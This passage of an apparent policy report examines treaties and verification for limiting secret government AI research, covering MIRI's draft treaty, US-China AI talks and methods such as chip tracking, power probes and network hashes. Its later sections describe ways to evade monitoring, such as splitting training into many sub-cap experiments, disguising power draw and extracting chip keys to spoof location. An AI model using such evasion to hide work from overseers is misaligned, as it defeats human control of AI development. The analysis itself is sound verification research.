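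A 1998 law in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the president deny an inspection of any American facility if the president determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. The convention contains no such right. Another government could copy the exception, and an inspection that either side can refuse on its own judgment cannot settle suspicions about a secret program. Supporters of the law can still reasonably argue that no treaty should force a president to expose an important secret to a hostile country's experts. The law also requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection when the site does not consent. This protects private companies, but at a government laboratory the main obstacle would be the president's refusal.

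### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. Both sides had suspended its inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In early 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in response, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

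Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's main limits for another year. President Trump did not take up the offer and called for a new treaty on the day New START expired. His officials want talks that include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported in the month of the expiration that no negotiations on new limits were active. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* was somewhat more hopeful because of reports that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep talking and develop a successor.

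The end of the treaty does not mean that either country will immediately deploy more warheads, and each can still use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines. They have no comparable way to count research projects inside a classified building. If a similar dispute ended inspections under a treaty on AI research, the parties could begin to suspect each other within weeks.

### The conditions that went with compliance

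Parties mostly complied with arms control treaties when they gave up large objects that the other side could count, and when both sides gave up something similar. The INF Treaty met both conditions. The Biological Weapons Convention met neither in practice, because nobody could count the weapons and the Soviet leadership kept its program after the United States had ended its own.

Inspectors also did much better when they had information from insiders. Pasechnik told Britain which institutes to visit, and defectors helped inspectors understand Iraq's programs. Taiwan ended its nuclear weapons work in 1988 after a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington demanded that Taiwan close a reactor. For AI research, protecting people who report secret projects could therefore help enforce a treaty as well as domestic law. But defectors appear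 by chance, and a laboratory that relied heavily on AI agents would employ fewer people who might defect.

A government that sincerely decides to give up a secret program can make that fairly easy to check. South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the bombs in 1993. It then let inspectors see its records and former weapons sites. Iraq disarmed but was not believed. In 2002 Kelly thought it "remotely possible" that both Russia and Iraq had ended their programs. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons program. Because Iraq had practiced deception for years, its later denials were worthless as evidence. A country that deleted a dangerous AI model might have similar trouble proving it.

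### Whether states give up only what they do not want

Skeptics think compliance records overstate what treaties achieve. In a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states usually obey treaties because the treaties mostly require what they would have done anyway, and that agreements demanding larger changes need stronger enforcement.

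Much of the evidence suggests that states accept limits mainly on weapons they are already willing to give up. Nixon renounced biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones. The United States then obeyed the convention, while the Soviet Union, which still wanted biological weapons, violated it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their bombs. In 1990, before the global ban on chemical weapons, American and Soviet leaders agreed to destroy most of their own stockpiles.

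The INF Treaty is the best evidence that an arms control treaty can change what states are willing to give up. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did, even though it had begun deploying its SS-20s only in 1976. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, but he also secured the removal of the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Neither government was likely to scrap all of its intermediate-range missiles on its own, but the treaty made a trade possible and let each side check that the other was complying.

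As the skeptics argue, a treaty cannot do much with a government determined to keep a program, but a government's willingness to give one up can change. A country might stop secret AI research that it considered valuable if its rival stopped too and inspectors could confirm it. Inspectors would need access to undeclared and classified sites in both countries. The United States withdrew a proposal for such access in 1987, gave its president power to refuse chemical weapons inspections in 1998 and rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001. To inspect a secret Chinese computing cluster, it would probably have to let Chinese inspectors into the laboratory in the test case.

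## International agreements on military AI and proposals to halt AI development

No international agreement limits AI research in classified government programs. The broadest agreements on AI leave out military work, and those that cover military AI mostly concern how armed forces use it. MIRI's draft treaty, the most detailed proposal for a limit that would bind governments, would ban large training runs everywhere and have China and the United States send inspectors into each other's computing facilities.

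### Agreements that leave out military work

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments to ensure that their AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This duty explicitly covers public authorities and private companies acting for them, whereas American bills leave unclear whether they cover agencies and contractors. The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but a signature alone does not bind a country to a treaty.

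Article 3 then contains three exceptions that could apply to the laboratory in the test case. It excludes matters of national defense from the convention. A government also "shall not be required to apply" the convention to national security activities, as long as they follow international law and respect its democratic institutions. The third exception covers research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A weapons laboratory could rely on the defense exclusion, an intelligence agency on the security exemption, and either on the research exclusion while its model was still in training.

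The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who write a yearly summary of research on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. The founding resolution limits both to the non-military domain. An intelligence agency's training run might count as non-military, but that would make little difference, because the panel reviews existing research and cannot demand files.

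### Declarations on military AI

The United States announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The declaration is not legally binding, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, armed forces should test their AI systems, train the people who use them, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications.

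That last measure does apply before a system is in use, but the test-case laboratory could satisfy it by having a senior official supervise the training run. The declaration places no limit on how capable the resulting model may be. An early version committed states to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version dropped that commitment.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" and China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. So the two countries most able to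 run the project in the test case have moved away from even these voluntary statements.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI proposed by the same two sponsors. It affirms that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, including development. But existing international law does not prohibit training a powerful model, and the resolution did not add such a prohibition.

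### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules.

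The convention's members met in Geneva for a week that November to review it. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a significant achievement.

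An agreement in Geneva would have done little to restrict the test case, a general-purpose model on an isolated cluster, because the talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The convention's earlier rules also tend to apply after a weapon has been built. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits states from using or transferring them but allows research and production.

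### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed for the first time that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Nover reported in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The statement is short and includes no way to verify compliance. Both governments probably intended to keep humans in charge anyway, so the agreement is weak evidence that either would give up something it wanted.

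The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026. In May, in Beijing, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, in Washington, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and planned to improve crisis communication between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Neither statement defines an incident. If the laboratory in the test case lost control of its agents, the United States could use the channel to warn China, but it would have no reason to use it for an ordinary secret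 training run.

In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose of the dialogue was to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

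Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to involve humans in military decisions, but he gave two versions of the agreement. In one, humans would take part in any military decision that AI makes, and in the other, only in launching major operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second is much narrower, since it could let AI choose individual targets once a person had approved an operation. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, although any limit on building it would need a definition.

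Neither version restricts AI research. A laboratory could use AI agents to design a far more capable successor, and a general who later followed that successor's advice to launch an attack would still comply with the agreement.

### The training limits in MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty and a commentary. The treaty is meant to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, until researchers have a long record of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. People could keep using existing models and developing narrow ones, such as software for self-driving cars.

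The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first two members of its Executive Council, which could later add others. The council would act by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, check how their owners use them and interpret the research rules day to day. Either country could veto the body's decisions. The director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

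The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the treaty would treat any unauthorized training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The limits are far below the threshold of 10^26 operations used in American laws and bills. The last column of the table shows how quickly the 25,000-chip cluster in the test case would reach each limit.

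| Size of the training run, in operations | Rule | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring | 17 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only approved methods | 17 minutes to 28 hours |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited | 28 hours |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Prohibited | 2.8 hours |

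Some models available in 2025 had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below these models because better methods will let later developers get more from the same amount of computing. The draft's definition of a training run includes large searches that train many versions of a model to find the best settings. Inspectors might therefore be able to count many of an AI agent's small experiments as one run, which most American proposals would not allow.

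To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it to a declared facility if it was not already in one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. The coalition would also monitor chip factories and refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out, giving them a reason to join.

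### The ban on research

Limits on computing would gradually stop working if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After four years at that rate, a developer could do with about 1.2 × 10^22 operations what takes 10^24 today, and the training run would be barely large enough to need approval. A single discovery can also have the effect of several ordinary advances. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

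The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI,
- methods for training across scattered sites or evading the limits,
- advances in making AI chips, and
- designs for faster or more efficient ones.

The technical body would ban some of this work and let the rest continue under monitoring. Countries also could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. The automated research in the test case would be banned even if each experiment were tiny, because the rule depends on the purpose of the work, not on who or what does it.

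Checking compliance with that rule would be much harder than counting chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the field is small, with roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and perhaps only hundreds who are critical to the most advanced models. But automated research weakens that argument, because a secret project that relied on AI agents would have fewer people to interview.

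Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that inspectors can detect the training of a new model more easily than forbidden research by an existing one. They considered this acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to advance AI research much on their own. That assessment no longer holds, since AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research. A treaty drafted today would need stronger rules on how laboratories use the models they already have.

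### Military and intelligence sites under the draft

The draft has no general exemption for national security. Each country promises not to conduct prohibited training runs or permit anyone in its territory to do so, so the limits would bind both agencies and contractors. The run in the test case would use 100 times the permitted maximum.

The approval rule for medium-sized runs would be harder for an agency to accept. To train a model with 10^23 operations, an American weapons laboratory would have to give the technical body all its training code and supervised access to all its data. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take away any data or storage devices, and the commentary mentions protecting classified data. Even so, a laboratory could hardly train a model on nuclear weapon designs this way.

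Article VII lets the technical body treat facilities differently according to how sensitive they are and how likely their owners are to use them for AI. A sensitive site could have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. Scher and colleagues explain that intelligence agencies and armed forces may own large clusters unrelated to AI and may not want them monitored. The technical body would still have to establish that nobody was using these clusters for forbidden work.

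The draft leaves the details of that compromise to later negotiation. The exception would be reasonable if the lighter checks still measured how much computing a cluster did and what kind. But if a government could get lighter checks just by classifying a building, it would put its forbidden research there. Scher and colleagues concede that the other countries might also consider the arrangement unfair.

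### Inspections and the response to violations

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, which would be due within five days. It could also request an inspection of any suspected site. After the Executive Council called for an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. During that time, officials from another country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

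But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, its first two members, could each veto an inspection of their own laboratories. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the draft is weaker because the convention gives the accused country no vote. Copying that rule would remove the veto, though it might make both governments less willing to sign. The draft also requires the inspected country to approve the inspectors.

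The draft partly compensates by relying on other sources of information. The United States and China would each run their own verification through their intelligence agencies, and would receive everything the technical body learned. People who reported violations would be protected from retaliation, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum.

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. A finding against the United States or China would again need that country's agreement. Under Article XII, however, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could act without waiting for the council. That member should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips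 or destroy a facility by military force.

Military force is a dangerous way to enforce a rule on research. Few governments would bomb a nuclear-armed country's laboratory over an ambiguous training run, so the threat is most credible against weaker states. A strike could also lead to war if the intelligence behind it was wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Scher and colleagues accept the risk because they believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone. Readers who think that unlikely will find military enforcement far out of proportion.

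### Whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or cyber operations

Deeks (2023), in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, considers the nuclear comparison deeply flawed and expects rules on national security AI to develop as rules on hostile cyber operations have. Without an international crisis, a global agreement on acceptable AI would be very hard to reach. Small groups of like-minded states would instead build AI tools that fit their values, and use spying, covert action, sanctions and prosecution against adversaries who misused theirs. For now, most work on norms would happen inside each country.

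The record of cyber agreements supports this pessimism. In 2015 a UN group that included American, Chinese and Russian experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. That December, Russian hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The same year, President Obama and President Xi promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

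Deeks's comparison with cyber operations fits a ban on AI research better than a cap on computing. A small team can write a hacking tool on ordinary computers, and the same is true of many AI applications and some AI research. Large training runs, however, need thousands of specialized chips. Scher and colleagues point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could track those chips somewhat as they track uranium, so the nuclear comparison is better for a cap on computing.

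Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, reach a different conclusion from Deeks but agree that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. They propose starting with openness and confidence-building, and adding limits as leaders become more worried. The dialogue and incident channel of 2026 resemble that first stage, although the Trump administration has not presented them as steps toward a limit.

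### The objection that a rival would cheat

Many opponents of research limits argue that a rival would cheat and that the country that obeyed would lose the race. Bessent made a related argument after the Shenzhen summit, saying that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a government can sign a ban and secretly expand the forbidden work. The stakes could be higher in AI, because a country whose models improved one another might gain an advantage that others could never reverse.

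The objection is strongest against one country stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a joint halt, they say, would gain perhaps two years if other countries did not join. They also acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead.

The argument's force against a verified treaty depends on how much a cheater could do in secret. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with about 10,000 H100-class chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. At the speed assumed in the test case, 1,000 hidden chips could pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about a month, but would need eight years to reach 10^26. A hidden project could therefore break the rule easily, but would take a long time to match what companies do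 openly now unless its researchers also found much more efficient methods. That possibility is another reason the treaty needs its research ban, which would be the hardest part for inspectors to check.

A government could also openly leave the treaty and put the chips it had kept for permitted work to prohibited uses. Scher and colleagues admit that this could leave other countries little time to respond. Destroying the chips would add years of warning but end the useful services that run on them.

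Supporters of a treaty also question whether the race is worth winning. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, the country that builds one first would be in as much danger as its rivals. This argument persuades only people who think loss of control is likely. Someone who expects engineers to solve the control problem during development has good reason to keep racing, and a leader who is unsure may fear a rival's victory more than an accident.

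Talks with a rival can have benefits even if they don't produce an agreed limit. Former American officials told Chow that the AI safety talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China would learn about the United States too, so the exchange is worthwhile only if each side gains more from reassurance than it loses by revealing secrets.

The objection that limits on AI would help rival states is much weaker against domestic oversight. If an agency tells a few people with clearances about a secret training run, China learns nothing unless someone leaks. A rule that delays the run does put the United States at a disadvantage in a race. Congress could reduce that disadvantage by requiring notice and record-keeping immediately, but letting a ban or a cap take effect only when the president certifies that China has accepted an equivalent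 limit and that the United States can check it.

### States without an independent overseer

A treaty matters most for countries where nobody outside the leadership can examine a secret program. In China, the Communist Party controls the armed forces, the legislature, the courts and the main news organizations. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a company could not easily refuse to help. If the leadership ordered a secret project like the one in the test case, no Chinese official could legally tell an independent body about it. Foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies would be the only outside check.

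The United States has more to gain from inspections than it might appear. Chinese analysts can already learn a lot about American programs from congressional hearings, published budgets, court cases and the press, while American analysts have far fewer such sources about China. But public oversight in the United States would not satisfy China, since Congress keeps some programs from most of its members and the president can fire inspectors general. Each government would therefore want its own inspectors at the other's sites.

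The same lack of independent institutions also makes a treaty easier to break. Soviet officials could prepare false explanations for visitors without worrying that a newspaper or legislature would contradict them. The draft's offer of asylum to whistleblowers is most valuable in such countries, although a scientist would still have to get the information out and leave safely with their family.

### The domestic law a treaty still needs

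An American signature would not make the treaty's rules enforceable in American courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation becomes binding domestic law only if the treaty itself has that effect or Congress passes a statute to carry it out. Congress passed such a statute for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998.

Article IX of the draft requires each country to create or empower an agency that can penalize people who do forbidden research, and to change its laws where necessary. It refers to "domestic researchers and organizations," which is about as vague as the "person or entity" in the Sanders-Casar bill. If Congress copied the draft's phrase, the United States would owe other countries a duty to stop forbidden research in its secret laboratories, but nobody in the United States could enforce that duty against them.

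Secrecy law would cause a second problem. Under the draft, a country may not prosecute someone who reports a violation in good faith, and nondisclosure agreements cannot prevent such a report. But an American researcher who described a classified program to an international body could go to prison under espionage laws that the draft does not mention. Congress would probably never allow people to send classified files directly to a body that shares everything with China. Congress could instead let them report to a cleared American official, who would have to tell the technical body about a possible violation without revealing the program's other secrets.

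A statute would also help if a president left the treaty. Presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A statute lasts until Congress repeals it or it expires. Congress might not want American laboratories to remain under a ban indefinitely after a treaty had collapsed, but it could keep the ban in place long enough to decide:

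> The agreement's limits on AI training and research apply to every department and agency of the United States and to its contractors, including in special access and controlled access programs. A person who reports a suspected violation to the cleared official designated under this Act commits no offense by doing so. If the United States withdraws from the agreement, these limits remain in force for 180 days unless Congress ends them sooner.

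## How inspectors could check AI computing without learning secrets

Enforcing a limit on AI research, whether it comes from a statute or a treaty, requires finding out what a laboratory's computers are doing. Inspectors could already count chips, read job records and interview staff. Other methods would reveal less about the laboratory's unrelated work, but researchers have mostly tested them on single chips, small models or simulated data.

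Two reports cover most of the options. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sets of checks that could back one another up: security features inside AI chips, taps on network cables, outside sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and espionage. It is a working paper from the research organization RAND and draws on 18 expert interviews. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the feasibility of dozens of methods and estimates how long each would take to develop. Both reports assume the cheater may be a national government with plenty of money and skill.

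Baker and colleagues break the inspector's job into four claims to check:

1. The work that the laboratory declared really happened.
2. That work obeys the rule.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
4. The laboratory has no large group of chips hidden elsewhere.

A cheater will look for the weakest of these checks, so strong evidence on three of the claims is worth little without the fourth.

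### How much computing a cluster can do

An inspector who knows the number and speed of a laboratory's chips can estimate how long a large training run would take. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume they average 40 percent of that speed. Together they would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and take 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to complete a run of 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 29 days. An inspector who visited every month would have nine chances to notice the run at the smaller cluster, but the larger cluster could start and finish one between visits.

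The 40 percent figure is an assumption, and a laboratory could exceed it. At full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach, the 10,000 chips would need only 116 days. The rated speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Nvidia's A100, for example, can do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit integers as with the 16-bit numbers common in training.

A laboratory can use the same arithmetic to show that it obeyed a limit. In what both reports call compute accounting, it proves what its chips were doing for so much of the time that the rest is too short for a forbidden run. At 40 percent of rated speed, the 10,000 chips can perform about 1.26 × 10^26 operations a year. The laboratory would have to account for just over a fifth of those operations to rule out a hidden run of 10^26, and more than 99 percent to rule out a run of 10^24, the maximum in MIRI's draft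 treaty.

Current methods probably can't achieve that last figure. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, for example, so a declared run of 10^25 operations might really take 1.5 × 10^25, as Scher and Thiergart point out. An inspector who accepted this explanation without checking it would leave room for a hidden run of 5 × 10^24.

### A thousand small experiments

Automated research could easily stay under a cap on single training runs. Suppose AI agents run a thousand experiments of 10^23 operations each. Together the experiments use 10^26 operations, as much as the run in the test case, but each is a thousandth of the cap. On the 10,000-chip cluster, one experiment takes about seven hours, and all thousand take 289 days, the same as the single large run. An inspector looking for a run above 10^26 operations would correctly report that there had been none.

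The same problem weakens one of the most practical proposals in the survey. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips must exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading code, and they think the method could be ready within a year. But one group of 128 chips could finish an experiment of 10^23 operations in about 23 days. The 78 groups in the 10,000-chip cluster could complete all thousand experiments in 289 days without exchanging training data between groups.

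An annual limit on a laboratory's total AI computing would cover the experiments and be easier to check, but it would not separate research from ordinary use. To separate them, an inspector must find out which jobs were training, which of those belonged to the same project, and whether AI agents or people chose them. Power meters can help only with the first question. The others require experiment records and interviews.

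Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing from their report, partly because checks based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from measurement error. In a June 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that figures such as total training operations are too coarse to catch secret AI development. Cankaya wants inspectors to have evidence that identifies every calculation a model makes. Such evidence would be much better suited to checking automated research, but collecting it requires far more equipment.

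### What inspectors would measure

The feasibility ratings in this table come from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024), except the one for interviews, which reflects the view of Baker and colleagues.

| Measurement | What the inspector collects | What it can show | Feasibility and lead time | Secret at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Serial numbers, locations, camera footage | The most computing a site could do | High, under a year | Size and location of the cluster |
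| Power use | Readings from a meter or probe | Whether chips are probably training a model | High, under two years, if inspectors first record permitted work | Work patterns, possibly model details |
| Network traffic | Data passing through cables, or digital fingerprints of it | Whether chips are working together, and whether records match the traffic | High, under a year, for speed limits; medium, two to five years, for secure devices that monitor chips | Anything that passes through the cable |
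| Workload records | Code, data, settings and saved copies of models | What the laboratory says it did | High, under a year | Almost everything |
| Repeated training steps | A sample of the records, rerun on a trusted computer | Whether the declared training happened | Medium, one to five years | Code, data and weights, if the computer leaks |
| Staff interviews | Answers to agreed questions | Hidden projects or tampering | Usable now, reliability unclear | Whatever the staff know |

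### Counting chips

Physical inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors would register each chip, check a random sample against the list, and use cameras to make sure nobody moved chips between visits.

Finding chips that a government has not declared is much harder. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. But companies had sold millions of AI chips before anyone kept a central record.

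Remote checks could replace some inspection visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspection as relatively established, though somewhat invasive to set up. A newer method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place, which shows the maximum distance between them. This is less invasive, but it needs a network connection that a classified cluster may not have. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

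Inspectors can learn little about what chips are for by counting them. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan, a supercomputer for simulating nuclear weapons, has more than 40,000 AMD processors of a type that can also train AI models.

### Measuring power

Training leaves a pattern in a chip's power use. In each training step, the model processes some data, the software works out how the model's internal numbers should change, and the chip updates them. During the update, the chip mostly moves data and draws noticeably less power. Using a finished model requires only processing data, with no update.

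*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) showed that an outside probe can detect this pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. An improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding another test raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

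Two months later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) described software that learned the pattern of permitted work on one chip, rather than the pattern of training, and raised an alarm at anything that didn't match. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

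These are good results for one chip running a small model, but inspectors would have to monitor thousands of chips. If each of the test case's 25,000 chips had its own monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would get more than 2,800 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. Kimpson's method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator ran training during that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without giving any sign of a problem.

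A meter on the whole building's power supply would be simpler to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in a cycle that repeats about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a detector for this rhythm on simulated data. The detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day's monitoring caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to get the same result.

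The simulation assumed that a single job used 90 percent of the AI power, with several small training runs always in the background. The detector therefore looks for one dominant run and would treat a few small experiments as normal. Other work with a similar repeating pattern can also trigger it, which could cause false alarms at a weapons laboratory where simulations advance in repeated steps.

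Power is a poor measure of how many operations a cluster performed. In principle, the calculation is simple:

> operations = (total energy − energy for cooling and other overhead) ÷ energy per operation

But the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation and the chip's settings, which the operator controls. This uncertainty could hide work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in measurements on A100 chips, a schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's full capacity. The theoretical worst case was 116 percent, which exceeds full capacity because the hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work.

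If the 41 percent figure applied to the cluster in the test case, a power meter could miss about 10^26 operations over 116 days, the entire forbidden run. In the most favorable case, where the inspector could also observe the chips' settings and repeat the declared work under the same conditions, the hidden share would fall to 5.9 percent, or about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The method would then be a useful check on a limit of 10^26, but the hidden operations would still be 15 times the maximum in MIRI's draft treaty.

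Power readings could also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and even its weights. Less detailed recordings are enough for inspectors. In the simulation of the building's power supply, a meter taking two readings a second was fast enough, whereas the probe on the single chip took ten million a second.

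### Watching network traffic

A network tap copies or analyzes the data that passes through a cable. To keep the data secret, the tap can give inspectors only a hash, a short digital fingerprint calculated from the data. Anyone who later has the original data can recalculate the hash to confirm that the data hasn't been changed, but recovering the data from the hash alone is impractical.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record hashes, or digital fingerprints, of all the traffic entering and leaving a data center. The operator would store the data, and inspectors would store the hashes. Inspectors could then pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data for a confidential check. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because optical splitters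 would let the operator see everything the device sent to the inspectors. The design is only a specification, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months.

The device is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of hidden work. It suits a company that sells AI services over the internet, but the laboratory in the test case could keep its successor model on an isolated cluster and send nothing out. Inspectors there would need taps on the cables between chips. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest taps would require redesigning some of the hardware around the chips, which is often proprietary.

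### Checking records and repeating the work

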